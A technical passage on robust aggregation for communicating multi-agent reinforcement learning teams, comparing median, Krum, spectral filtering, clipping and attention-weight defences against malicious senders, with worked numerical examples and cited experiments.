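Some differences between honest messages come only from the agents' different viewpoints. Suppose three agents stand at positions 2, 5 and 9 on a line and see a target at 12. If each reports its own distance to the target, they send 10, 7 and 3, and the median, 7, is the right distance only for the agent at position 5. If each adds its own position first, all three send 12. Using a common frame like this gives a malicious sender no new power, since the proofs already assume it can send anything. But it requires messages with a known geometric meaning, which learned vectors often lack, and it depends on honest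 agents knowing their own position and heading. A heading error of one degree misplaces an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres. A common frame also doesn't increase the number of agents that observed the target.

Agents can instead send estimates of one shared quantity, such as the target's position. Estimates from agents that have seen the target differ mainly by sensor noise, so they resemble gradients and the theorems fit them well. But if three of five agents haven't seen it and guess the centre of the map, the median will be near the centre. It is better to let them mark the value as unknown and take the median over the rest, which again requires 2f + 1 witnesses. The messages also get longer. A map of a 14 × 14 grid takes 196 numbers, against the 48 or 64 in the architectures described earlier, and some of the guarantees weaken with length. Agents could pool what they know over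 several rounds before acting, but that takes time and could let false values spread into honest estimates.

Another option is to merge the teammates' recommended actions instead of their messages. Two teammates may send very different vectors that both imply "brake", and actions usually have fewer coordinates than messages. The certified policy described above does something similar by combining decisions made from small samples of messages. Merging actions works when the right action is the same from every honest teammate's point of view. When it isn't, the median can choose an action that nobody recommended. If two teammates advise steering hard left (−1) and two advise hard right (+1) around an obstacle, the median is 0, which means driving straight ahead. With several coordinates, the median can also combine the steering from one plan with the braking from another. It can also ignore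 useful advice, as when four teammates recommend continuing the search and only the scout recommends turning back.

The remaining option is to add information from outside the messages by using the receiver's own observation. A server in federated learning usually has nothing comparable. Allouah and colleagues point out that peers can compare incoming vectors with their own, while a central server has no vector it can rely on. Ruan and colleagues note that methods that score workers' trustworthiness typically need clean data at the server. An agent, however, has its own sensors, and if it can see the cell where the scout reports a target, it can tell the two situations apart and reject a false report however many teammates repeat it.

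But the receiver can only check claims about what it can see, and it had little need of the message for those. It can also score each teammate on the claims it can check and apply that score to the rest, but a malicious sender that knows what the receiver can see will tell the truth about that and lie about everything else. The receiver can also go and look, which settles the question but takes time, and in a case like the car at the junction there may be no time for that.

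## Proofs about long messages

The median can go wrong even when honest teammates send similar messages, because a message has many coordinates and small errors in them add up.

### Small errors in many coordinates

In this example, the same five senders send messages of d numbers. The four honest values in every coordinate are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, assigned to the honest senders at random, separately for each coordinate. The honest average is therefore always 1.05. If the malicious sender puts 1.1 in every coordinate, the sorted values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.1, which is 0.05 too high in every coordinate.

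An error of 0.05 in each of d coordinates moves the vector by 0.05√d, which is 0.4 for 64 numbers and 1.6 for 1,024. Longer honest messages are also farther apart, but their differences are spread across all directions, so their standard deviation along any one direction fixed in advance is still about 0.11. The median's errors all point along the diagonal on which every coordinate rises together.

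| Message length | Error of the median | That error in honest standard deviations along the diagonal | Error of the mean | Distance of an honest message from the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 1,024 | 1.60 | 14.3 | 0.32 | 3.58 |

The attack is also hard to spot. When each message has 64 numbers, the malicious one is 0.4 from the honest average, less than half as far as a typical honest message. The mean handles this attack five times better than the median does, but an attacker who sent a more extreme message could move the mean any distance.

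If the receiver's policy reacts to a single coordinate, the error that matters is still 0.05. If it reacts to many, the attacker can send 1.0 in some coordinates and 1.1 in others so that the errors add up along almost any direction. For a random direction, the total error along it is about 80% of the maximum. An attacker who knows the policy can compute the worst combination.

With the same L and γ as before, the limit on lost return rises at d = 64 from 10 to 80, out of a possible 100. Beyond d = 100, the limit exceeds 100 and so no longer constrains the loss.

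The robustness coefficients of Allouah and colleagues don't contain d because they compare the error with the total honest variance, which is summed over all coordinates and so also grows with d. In the table, the median's error is 45% of an honest message's distance from the average at every d. A long message therefore isn't a problem in itself. If the encoder scales every message to norm 1, the individual numbers shrink as d grows and the error need not grow. Length becomes a problem when honest messages vary independently in many directions and the policy is sensitive to a shift along one of them.

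### What the best estimators achieve

Statisticians usually assume that the variance of honest vectors is at most σ² along every direction. Under this assumption, if a fraction ε = f/n of the messages are malicious, no estimator can guarantee an error much below σ√ε, even for single numbers. As in the scout example, if a fraction ε of the messages are at σ/√ε and the rest are at 0, their variance is about σ², and the honest average is σ√ε if the distant messages are honest and 0 if they are malicious.

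*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes estimators whose error stays of order σ√ε whatever the vector length d. Rules that handle each coordinate separately can make an error of that size in every coordinate, so their total error can be of order σ√(εd). *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) lists this larger figure for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra dependence on d in the theorems of Yin and colleagues to this larger error. If one sender in ten is malicious (ε = 0.1) and constants are ignored, the best estimators have an error of 0.32σ at any length, while the coordinate-wise rules have an error of 2.5σ at d = 64 and 10σ at d = 1,024.

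If the honest vectors follow a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, the figures improve to ε√d and ε, but they still differ by a factor of √d. In the experiments in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the error of the older estimators likewise grew with the dimension, while the error of spectral filtering, which removes vectors that stand out along the direction of greatest variation, stayed close to the sampling noise. All of these comparisons assume many more vectors than a team has members.

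### Results that depend on the axes

A coordinate-wise median also depends on which axes the encoder learned. For example, the coordinate-wise median of the messages (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, take the median, and rotate back, we get (0.5, 0.5). The mean is (1/3, 1/3) either way.

Training a team with averaging does little to favour one set of axes over another, because rotating every message and adding the reverse rotation to the receiver's first layer would leave the team's behaviour unchanged. Functions applied to each number separately at the end of the encoder, such as a cutoff at zero, do favour some axes. So it is partly chance whether an important fact, such as "a car is coming from the left", lies along one axis, where the median limits the error to 0.05, or along a diagonal, where the limit is 0.05√d.

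Gradients have this problem too, but each coordinate of a gradient at least belongs to a particular parameter of the model.

### Vectors that no honest sender would produce

Suppose the target is in one of three rooms, and each sender puts a 1 in the coordinate for the room where it believes the target is and a 0 in the others. If three senders send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which no honest sender would produce. The range proof still holds because 0 is within the honest range in each coordinate, but it doesn't guarantee that the combination is one an honest sender would send.

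No sender would produce the mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), either. But a policy trained with averaging has received many such mixtures, and it may never have received a vector of zeros.

An attacker can exploit this. If two honest senders name room A and two name room B, a fifth sender can set the median to A by naming A, to B by naming B, or to no room by naming C.

When a team is small and its messages are long, no aggregator can guarantee that its output is a weighted average of the honest messages. Suppose one of five messages is malicious, and none of the five is a combination of the other four with coefficients that add up to 1, as is typical when d is at least 4. Any weighted average of the five then has unique weights. If the first sender could be the malicious one, its weight must be 0, and the same is true of the other four. But the weights must add up to 1, so no output meets the guarantee.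 The same argument applies to any team of up to d + 1 senders, which is 65 senders for messages of 64 numbers. An aggregator for such a team can therefore only keep the influence of a malicious message small.

### Geometric median, medoid and soft medoid

The rules in this group use distances between whole vectors, so they give the same result whichever way the axes point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n messages. There is no general formula for it with three or more long vectors, but a simple procedure finds it by starting from the mean and repeatedly replacing the current point with a weighted average of the messages. Each weight is 1 divided by that message's distance from the current point. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) gives a stopping rule with an explicit limit on the remaining error.

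The proof for the median in the section on the median and the trimmed mean uses only the fact that the median has the smallest total distance to the messages, so it also works for the geometric median. If most senders are honest, the error is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average distance of the honest messages from their own average. In the room example, the geometric median of the three messages is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean.

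The geometric median's error still grows with message length. If each message pulls the merged point toward itself with a force of 1, the forces cancel at the geometric median, unless it coincides with one of the messages. If the malicious message is far away, at right angles to all the differences between the honest ones, it pulls with its full force of 1 in that direction. The four honest messages are each about 0.89 away from their average when d = 64, and when the merged point moves by δ toward the malicious message, only a fraction δ/√(0.8 + δ²) of each honest pull opposes the move. The forces balance when four times this fraction equals 1, at δ ≈ 0.23. For d = 1,024, they balance at δ ≈ 0.92, because longer honest messages are farther from their average and a smaller fraction of each pull opposes the same move. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*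 (2016) states more generally that the error grows like ε√d for normally distributed vectors.

The medoid is the received message with the smallest total distance to the others. Because somebody sent it, it is never "nowhere" in the room example. Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues used it to merge model parameters in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*. They point out that the medoid can be at an extreme when all the vectors lie on the edge of the group. Long messages normally lie this way. Choosing one message also discards everything the other honest senders reported.

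Their soft medoid gives sender i a weight proportional to exp(−Dᵢ/T), where Dᵢ is the total distance from message i to the others and T is a temperature setting. The result approaches the medoid as T falls to 0 and the mean as T grows. They prove that the medoid and the soft medoid both stay bounded as long as healthy senders are a majority.

A bounded error can still be large if T is too high. If four honest senders agree exactly, a malicious one does best by sending a message about 0.36T away from theirs, which moves the result by about 0.03T. So T should be small compared with the distances between honest messages. Those distances grow like √d, so T has to change with the message length d.

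### Krum and the single large coordinate

Krum comes from federated learning. For each message, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other messages, and it outputs the message with the lowest total. Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3, which means five senders for one malicious and seven for two. A malicious message then can't get a low total just by being close to other malicious messages, because at least two of the neighbours counted are honest. An honest message always has enough other honest messages near it or far from it to fill its list of neighbours. Comparing the two totals shows that with one malicious sender, the distance from Krum's output to the nearest honest message is at most the largest distance between two honest messages.

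The medoid satisfies a similar limit. Suppose that it is the one malicious message. Let A be its average distance to the n − 1 honest messages and D the average distance between two honest messages. Its total distance can't exceed that of any honest message, so, averaging over the honest messages,

(n − 1)A ≤ (n − 2)D + A

and therefore A ≤ D. The chosen message is on average no farther from the honest messages than they are from one another.

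A limit on the distance between messages still allows a large error in one coordinate when messages are long. Suppose the coordinates of honest messages vary independently with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest messages is then about 2dσ², where d is the number of coordinates. A malicious message that copies the true average in every coordinate is only about dσ² from an honest message in squared distance, so it can add another dσ² and still be as close as honest messages are to each other. Putting all of that into one coordinate shifts it by σ√d, which is eight honest standard deviations for 64 numbers and 32 for 1,024. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) bases its attack on this kind of shift, which grows like √d, and argues that a proof of convergence is not enough, because training can converge to a useless model.

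The coordinate-wise median would hold that one coordinate to an error of 0.05, but it lets through small errors in every coordinate. The same paper proposes Bulyan, which combines the two approaches. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes Bulyan as applying Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 messages, then averaging the n − 4f − 2 values closest to their median in each coordinate. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3. With seven senders and one malicious, it takes the coordinate-wise median of three selected messages.

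Krum's formal guarantee has a condition that may fail for messages. Define

η = √(2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)])

Krum's expected output is guaranteed to point in roughly the right direction if η times the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one is less than the length of the true gradient. With five senders, one of them malicious, η is about 4.2. The condition holds in the running example with d = 64, because 4.2 × 0.89 is about 3.8 and the average message has length 8.4. It fails when the average honest message is close to zero, which could happen when most teammates have nothing to report.

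### Spectral filtering

Spectral filtering is the main practical way to reach an error of order σ√ε. It removes messages step by step:

1. Compute the average of the messages and the direction along which they vary most.
2. If the variance along that direction is no larger than honest messages would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove messages at random, with a higher probability for those farther from the average along that direction, and go back to step 1.

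The filter works because malicious senders can't move the average without adding variance. To move it by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of the messages must be about δ/ε away on average in that direction, which adds at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. If the variance is at most Cσ² in every direction, where C is a constant, δ is at most about σ√(Cε), regardless of message length. Malicious messages scattered in random directions may survive the filter, but as Diakonikolas and Kane explain, their errors mostly cancel.

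Plain averaging already works well against the attack at the start of this section, with an error of 0.08 at d = 64. The filter is meant to stop the attacker from pushing the average much farther.

A team of agents may have too few senders for these proofs to apply. The proof in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) allows at most one malicious vector in twelve, so a team with one bad sender needs at least eleven honest ones. In tests on gradients, the method still worked with one in five malicious. Diakonikolas and Kane require many more vectors, roughly d/ε, for the honest ones to have predictable variance in every direction. With ε = 0.1, that is 640 vectors for messages of 64 numbers and about 10,000 for messages of 1,024.

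The running example shows the problem with having fewer messages. The four honest messages of 64 numbers have a total variance of 0.8. Four points differ from one another in at most three independent directions, so the variance in at least one of these directions is 0.27 or more. The standard deviation there is at least 0.52, nearly five times the 0.11 along a direction fixed in advance. The filter has to tolerate that much variation to keep the honest messages, so an attacker can deviate by a similar amount without being removed. One of the thresholds that Zhu and colleagues use contains the factor 1 + d log(d/p)/(nε), where p is the allowed probability of failure. For ten senders, one of them malicious, and d = 64, this factor is above 64 even without the logarithm.

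A small team also has less to gain from the filter. Since n − f honest messages vary in at most n − f − 1 directions, their total variance is at most n − f − 1 times their largest variance in any one direction. For twelve senders with one malicious, the coefficient of Allouah and colleagues therefore limits the trimmed mean's error to 2.6 times the largest honest standard deviation, at any message length. The theorem of Lee and colleagues limits the filter's expected error to √20 × (2/ε + 2) times that standard deviation, which is 116 times for ε = 1/12. Errors in practice are usually far below such limits, but for a team of this size the trimmed mean has the lower proven limit.

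| Rule | Fewest senders for one malicious | Work per merge, without constants and logarithms | Same result if the axes rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | 3 | nd | No |
| Geometric median | 3 | nd per step | Yes |
| Medoid, soft medoid | 3 | n²d | Yes |
| Krum | 5 | n²d | Yes |
| Bulyan | 7 | n²d | No |
| Spectral filtering | 12 in the proof by Lee and colleagues | nd to εnd³ | Yes |

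The amount of computation matters for gradients with millions of numbers. Choudhary and colleagues showed that filters lose their main advantage when they cut long gradients into chunks to save time, because the errors of the chunks add up just as the errors of coordinates do. In several tests with one malicious vector in five, their attack reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%. Messages of 64 numbers don't need to be cut, since even εnd³ is only about 260,000 operations for ten senders, one of them malicious.

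### Shorter messages

Since the error grows like √d, sending fewer numbers reduces it, as long as the remaining numbers don't vary more than before. In the running example, cutting the message from 64 numbers to 16 would then halve the median's error, from 0.4 to 0.2. But if training puts the same total variance into 16 numbers, the standard deviation of each one doubles, and the error stays at 0.4.

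Random projection has this drawback. It multiplies each message by a random matrix to get a shorter vector, and it nearly preserves the distances between messages, so the total variance and the median's error stay about the same. Lee and colleagues use it for a different purpose, to find the direction of greatest variation quickly, and then average the original vectors. Their formula for the projected length, log(d)/0.1², gives about 416 for d = 64 with natural logarithms, which is more than six times the original length.

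A designer could instead record honest messages during training, find the few directions in which they vary, and discard any part of an incoming message that lies outside those directions. This removes one kind of impossible vector, since the merged message can no longer contain a component that honest messages never had. It doesn't limit what the attacker does within the remaining directions.

### Taking the median of a few outputs

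The receiver can also run its policy on each message separately and take a median of the outputs. In the traffic junction, each run gives two scores, one for advancing and one for braking. Each coordinate then has a fixed meaning, and the number of coordinates equals the number of actions, however long the messages are.

Taking the median of each score separately can still reverse a decision on which all honest teammates agree. Suppose four honest messages give "brake" scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and "advance" scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, so each scores braking 1 higher than advancing. If a malicious message gives −100 for braking and 100 for advancing, the medians become 3 and 4, and the car advances. The receiver should instead take the median of the difference between the two scores, which is 1 here, so the car brakes. With two actions and an odd number of senders, this is equivalent to a majority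 vote, so no minority can overturn honest teammates who agree. With more actions, the receiver can choose the action that the most messages score highest, which also protects a unanimous honest majority.

This method takes n runs of the policy instead of one, and the policy must learn to act on a single message. It also can't combine facts from different teammates. Suppose one teammate reports that the left road is blocked and another reports that the right road is blocked. The first message alone is a reason to go right, and the second alone is a reason to go left. Only a receiver that merges the two before deciding can work out that it should stop.

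## Clipping messages and bounding their weight

A receiver can also average the messages but limit how much any one of them contributes. Unusual honest messages, which often have no effect on a median, then still have some effect on the result, but so do malicious ones.

### Influence functions

An influence function measures how much a single value affects an estimate. It is the change in the estimate when a value z is added to a large sample with a tiny weight, divided by that weight. For the mean, it equals z minus the mean, which grows without limit as z moves away from the mean. In the running example, adding z to the four honest values moves the mean by (z − 1.05)/5, or 19.79 for z = 100. The median moves from 1.05 to 1.1 for every z of 1.1 or more, so its influence is bounded.

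An estimator with bounded influence can still have a low breakdown point. The trimmed mean with b = 1 withstands any single value, but it rose to about 34 when two senders sent 100.

### Clipping by length

Norm clipping shortens every message that is longer than a radius R and leaves the others alone:

clip(m) = m × min(1, R/|m|)

where |m| is the length of m as a vector. All clipped messages lie within R of zero, so any two of them are at most 2R apart. Replacing one sender's message therefore moves the average of n messages by at most 2R/n, and replacing f of them moves it by at most 2fR/n. This holds for any message length, any honest spread and any number of malicious senders.

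In the running example, R = 1.2 leaves the honest values unchanged. A malicious 100 becomes 1.2 and the average is 1.08, but a malicious −100 becomes −1.2 and the average falls to 0.6, compared with a median of 1.0. Norm clipping does badly here because the honest values are close to one another but far from zero. With messages of 64 numbers, the honest ones have a norm of about 8.4, so R must be about 8.6 to leave them unclipped. A malicious message pointing the opposite way then moves the result by about 3.4, more than eight times the median's error of 0.4.

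Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, proved that clipping at any fixed radius before a robust aggregator removes the guarantee that its error is bounded in terms of the honest variance. If all honest senders send 3, the honest variance is zero and the guarantee requires a result of 3, but with a radius R of 1.2 the result can't exceed 1.2. They also tested a fixed radius on handwritten digits, with three attackers and ten honest workers holding very different data. It stopped an attack that reversed gradients but failed completely against one that flipped labels.

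This objection is weaker for messages. A team can train with clipping in place, so its policy learns to use the average of clipped messages, which an attack can shift by at most 2fR/n. The receiver has to do the clipping, since a malicious sender would skip it. But a small R doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. If training halves every message and doubles the weights in the receiver's first layer, the team acts exactly as before, and an error half as large has the same effect on its decisions. The bound is therefore useful only if there is also a limit on how strongly the policy reacts to changes in the average.

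### Centered clipping

If honest messages are close together but far from zero, the receiver can clip their distances from a reference point v near them. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed this rule, centered clipping, in *Learning from History*. One step replaces v with

v + (1/n) × [c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ], where cᵢ = (mᵢ − v) × min(1, R/|mᵢ − v|)

By default, the algorithm starts from the previous round's aggregate and takes one step, but the receiver can repeat the step from the new v. A single step from zero gives norm clipping.

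With messages 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, v = 0 and R = 0.5, all five differences from v exceed 0.5, so clipping reduces each to 0.5. Adding their average to v gives a new v of 0.5. The differences are now 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 99.5, and clipping reduces the last three to 0.5. All five now average 0.48, so v becomes 0.98. The table compares this with other choices.

| Start | Radius | After one step | After two steps | After many steps |
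|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.175 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.84 | 3.41 | 3.55 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.175 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 3.06 | 3.45 | 3.55 |

A small radius R gives a small final error, but each step can move v by at most R, so a bad start takes many steps to correct. From a good start, extra steps make the result slightly worse because the malicious message shifts v again every time.

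A short calculation gives the error when every honest message is within R of v. The honest messages enter the average unchanged, and each malicious one counts as a point at most R from v. If v is a distance D from the honest average, one step gives an error of at most

(f/n) × (D + R)

and many steps give at most fR/(n − f). For v = 1.1 and R = 0.5 these are 0.11 and 0.125, which match the table. The radius must cover the honest spread, so this error also grows like √d when the numbers in a message vary independently.

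### The theorem and its conditions

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a bound that also allows for clipped honest messages. It assumes that at most one message in ten is malicious and that the honest ones are independent draws from one distribution, with an expected squared distance between any two of at most ρ². With suitable radii, after l steps from a starting point whose expected squared distance from the honest average is D²,

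expected (error)² ≤ 3 × (9.7f/n)ˡ × D² + 4000 × (f/n) × ρ²

The first part depends on the starting point and shrinks with each step, by roughly half at f/n = 0.05 but by only 3% at f/n = 0.1. If D is at most ρ, one step reduces the error to the order of the second part.

The second part has the best possible form, but its constant is very large. At f/n = 0.1 it allows an error of 20ρ, and the radius in the proof is about 10ρ when starting with D = ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues said they had not tried to optimize the constants.

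Few teams of agents meet the conditions, because one malicious sender in five is too many and honest teammates' messages rarely come from one distribution. The proof is also for a modified algorithm, which uses two thirds of the messages to find a starting point and the rest for the final step. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) notes that the original algorithm has a similar guarantee under a stronger limit on large honest deviations. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* removes the assumption that honest messages are random draws and instead limits how far they lie from their average. It still allows at most one malicious sender in ten, and its constant is 8000.

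### The best radius

A smaller radius limits malicious messages but also shortens more honest ones. An honest message at distance r from v, where r is greater than R, loses r − R, which is less than r²/R. Shi and colleagues used this to separate the error of a single step into a part from clipped honest messages and a part from malicious ones. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) works out the radius that balances the two. If S is the sum of the squared distances of the honest messages from v, the error is at most

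S/(nR) + fR/n

where the comparison is with the result the receiver would get if the malicious senders had sent v itself. The limit is smallest at R = √(S/f), where it equals 2√(fS)/n.

For the running example, a reference point of 1.1 gives a best radius of about 0.24 and a limit of 0.10, compared with 2.1 and 0.84 for a reference point of 0. A better reference point reduces the honest distances and allows a smaller radius. But a receiver can't compute S without knowing which messages are honest, and the same paper cautions that it is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds when the radius is an estimate.

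### Clipping as a reweighted average

Centered clipping is an M-estimator, a rule that picks the point v with the smallest total loss, where each message's loss depends on its distance r from v. At the minimum, v is a weighted average of the messages, and each message's weight is the slope of the loss at r divided by r. Since the weights depend on v, the usual method recomputes them at each step, as in the procedure for the geometric median.

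| Rule | Weight at distance r | Pull on the result (weight × r) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | r |
| Huber | 1 up to R, then R/r | r up to R, then R |
| Geometric median | 1/r | 1 |
| Tukey's biweight | (1 − r²/R²)² up to R, then 0 | At most 0.29R, and 0 beyond R |

For single numbers, each rule's influence function is proportional to its pull. Huber's loss is quadratic up to R and linear beyond it, so the pull stops growing at R. Huber's loss gives messages the same weights as centered clipping, and the two methods end at the same point. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* points out that this point approaches the mean as R grows and the geometric median as R shrinks.

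The usual method divides by the sum of the weights, while centered clipping divides by n and so takes smaller steps. Starting from 0 with R = 0.5, the usual method reaches 1.29 after one step and 1.175 after two, while centered clipping reaches 0.50 and then 0.98.

The biweight is a redescending rule, so a message's pull falls back to zero as its distance from the current estimate grows, and distant messages are ignored. Starting at 1.1 with R = 0.5, it gives the malicious message of 100 no weight and returns 1.06 after one step, which is closer to the honest average than any result in the earlier table. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. Starting at 0, every message is beyond the cutoff and there is nothing to average. Starting at 100, only the malicious message has any weight, so the result stays at 100 even though four of the five senders are honest. A redescending rule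 would also give a lone scout no weight if the scout's message were far enough from the others.

### Reference points for messages

Clipping around the previous aggregate suits federated learning with momentum, where the vectors change slowly from round to round. A receiver's messages can change completely within one step, for example when a car comes into view, and the previous aggregate is then a poor center. An attacker can also influence the previous aggregate, and *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that exploits this.

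Other senders cannot alter the receiver's own encoding of its observation. In a team with a shared encoder, that encoding has the same format as the messages, so the receiver can clip messages around it. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, used the same approach for workers that train without a server, with each worker clipping its neighbours' parameters around its own. In one test, they attached 11 attackers to a ring of five honest workers, so that one honest worker had more malicious neighbours than honest ones. Training succeeded with clipping but failed with the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

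Another of their tests, which had no attackers, resembles the scout problem. A single link connected two groups of ten workers, one holding the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean or the geometric median, models in the first group stayed at 50% accuracy because those rules discarded the one vector from the other group. Clipping did as well as plain averaging. But these workers exchanged parameters for 900 rounds, so many small contributions could add up, whereas a scout's warning may have only one step to take effect.

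A third candidate for the starting point is the median of the current messages, which needs no history and stays within the range of the honest messages. One or two clipping steps from the median would restore some of the influence that a lone message loses under the median.

None of these reference points helps the receiver tell an honest scout from a false one, but clipping turns the average into a count of reports. With five senders, v = 0 and R = 0.5, each report of 1 adds 0.1 to the result, and a larger value adds no more. If the receiver treats negative values as 0 and acts only when the result is above fR/n, f malicious senders can't invent a target. The receiver also needs only 2f + 1 witnesses to detect a real target, the minimum for any rule. A trained policy could learn such a threshold, but training without attackers doesn't reward it for doing so.

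### The radius when the spread changes

Honest messages may be nearly identical while cars are far apart on the open road, but differ widely when they meet at a junction. A fixed clipping radius is therefore either too large for the open road or so small that it clips important warnings at the junction.

Some experiments suggest that the choice of clipping radius matters little in federated learning. Karimireddy et al. trained an image classifier with 5 of 25 workers malicious and found similar accuracy at radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. He et al. likewise found little difference across radii from 0.1 to 10.

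The radius can also depend on the current messages. Allouah and colleagues clip the k longest vectors to the length of the next longest, where k is 2f(n − f)/n rounded down. With five senders, one of them malicious, this shortens the longest message to the length of the second longest. The clipping raises the upper bound on the robustness coefficient κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f), and the output is never longer than the longest honest message. In a CIFAR-10 test with 17 workers, one of them malicious, and very uneven data, adding clipping to nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the median raised the worst accuracy across five attacks from 13.7% to 62.7%. He and colleagues instead compute the radius from the distances to a worker's closest neighbours, leaving out as much weight as the attackers might hold.

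Both rules can erase the scout's report. When four messages are 0 and one is 1, the second-longest length and the distance to the closest neighbours are both 0, so the radius is 0 and the report disappears, as it does with the median. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum radius R₀, which lets any lone sender, honest or malicious, have an effect of up to R₀/n. The radius could also depend on the receiver's own observation, for example by being larger near a junction, since teammates' messages can't alter that observation directly.

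These tests all used gradients or model parameters, and none measured how clipping affects a team of acting agents. Defences tested on such teams use other methods. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) has each receiver lower the weight of messages that look unreliable given its own information, and *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* relies on decisions from small samples of messages. Clipping would probably need changes for receivers that use attention, because a malicious sender with attention weight α can still move the result by up to 2αR after clipping at R, which is nearly 2R when α is close to 1.

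## How one sender can capture attention, and what a cap on its weight does

Clipping limits the size of a malicious message but not the attention weight it gets. Under softmax attention, each sender helps set its own weight, and a small advantage in score is enough to give one sender nearly all the weight.

### How little it takes

Suppose five senders have equal scores, so that each gets a weight of 0.2. If one of them raises its score by g, its weight becomes

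exp(g) / (exp(g) + n − 1)

For g = 5, exp(g) is about 148.4, so the sender takes 148.4/152.4, or 97.4%. The other four get 0.66% each.

| Score advantage | 5 senders | 10 senders | 100 senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 69.1% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 94.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.6% |

Adding honest teammates offers little protection. To take half the attention weight among n senders, one sender needs a score advantage of ln(n − 1), which is 1.4 for five senders and only 4.6 for a hundred.

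The attacker doesn't need to send unusual values either. If four honest teammates send 1 to report a hidden car, and a malicious one sends 0 with an attention score 5 higher than theirs, the merged value is 0.026. Clipping doesn't change the 0 because it is already in the normal range.

Multiplying a key (which TarMAC calls a signature) by 10 multiplies its score by 10. A malicious sender that knows nothing about the query can exploit this by sending a key with a very large norm in a random direction. About half the time, the key's dot product with the query is positive, and the sender's message then gets nearly all the attention weight.

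A sender that knows the query can capture attention with small changes to its key. If every entry in the query is 1 or −1, shifting each entry in the key by ε, with the same sign as the matching query entry, raises the score by ε√s, where s is the number of entries in the key. A score advantage of 5 requires a shift of 1.25 per entry for TarMAC's 16 entries, 0.63 for 64 entries and 0.16 for 1,024.

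### Evidence from image models

The clearest experiments on attention capture come from vision transformers, which cut an image into squares, turn each square into a vector called a token, and let the tokens exchange information by attention. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) began with random vectors instead of images. Each number in a vector had mean μ and variance 1. Each vector was multiplied by −w to give its query and by w to give its key. The attacker could change one vector, by at most ε in each number, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that vector's key at least 99% of their attention weight.

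The ε needed for success fell as w, μ or the length of the vectors rose, because shifting the vector by ε raises its score by w²με√s on average. Doubling w therefore cuts the necessary shift to a quarter. The mean matters because it separates the queries from the keys. When all the queries lie far away in the same direction, moving one key toward them raises its score with every query. Agents that run the same network may well have similar queries, though these experiments didn't test that.

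Training pushed real models toward the vulnerable range. In the first layer of the ViT-B model, the largest singular value of the combined query and key weights, which measures how strongly they can amplify a change, rose from 0.8 to 61 during training.

Ordinary gradient attacks, which repeatedly change the input in whatever direction most increases the model's error, mostly fail to exploit this weakness. A small change in a sender's score changes its weight α at a rate of α(1 − α), which is 0.16 at a weight of 20% and 0.0065 at 0.66%. An attacker that starts with little weight therefore gains almost nothing from a slightly higher score. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They avoided this problem by maximizing the scores directly, before the softmax.

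The attack changed one 16 × 16 pixel square in the top left corner of each of 1,000 test photographs. That square was one of 196 tokens in the smaller images and one of 576 in the larger ones.

| Model and image width | Accuracy, no attack | Ordinary gradient attack | With the score term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
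| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

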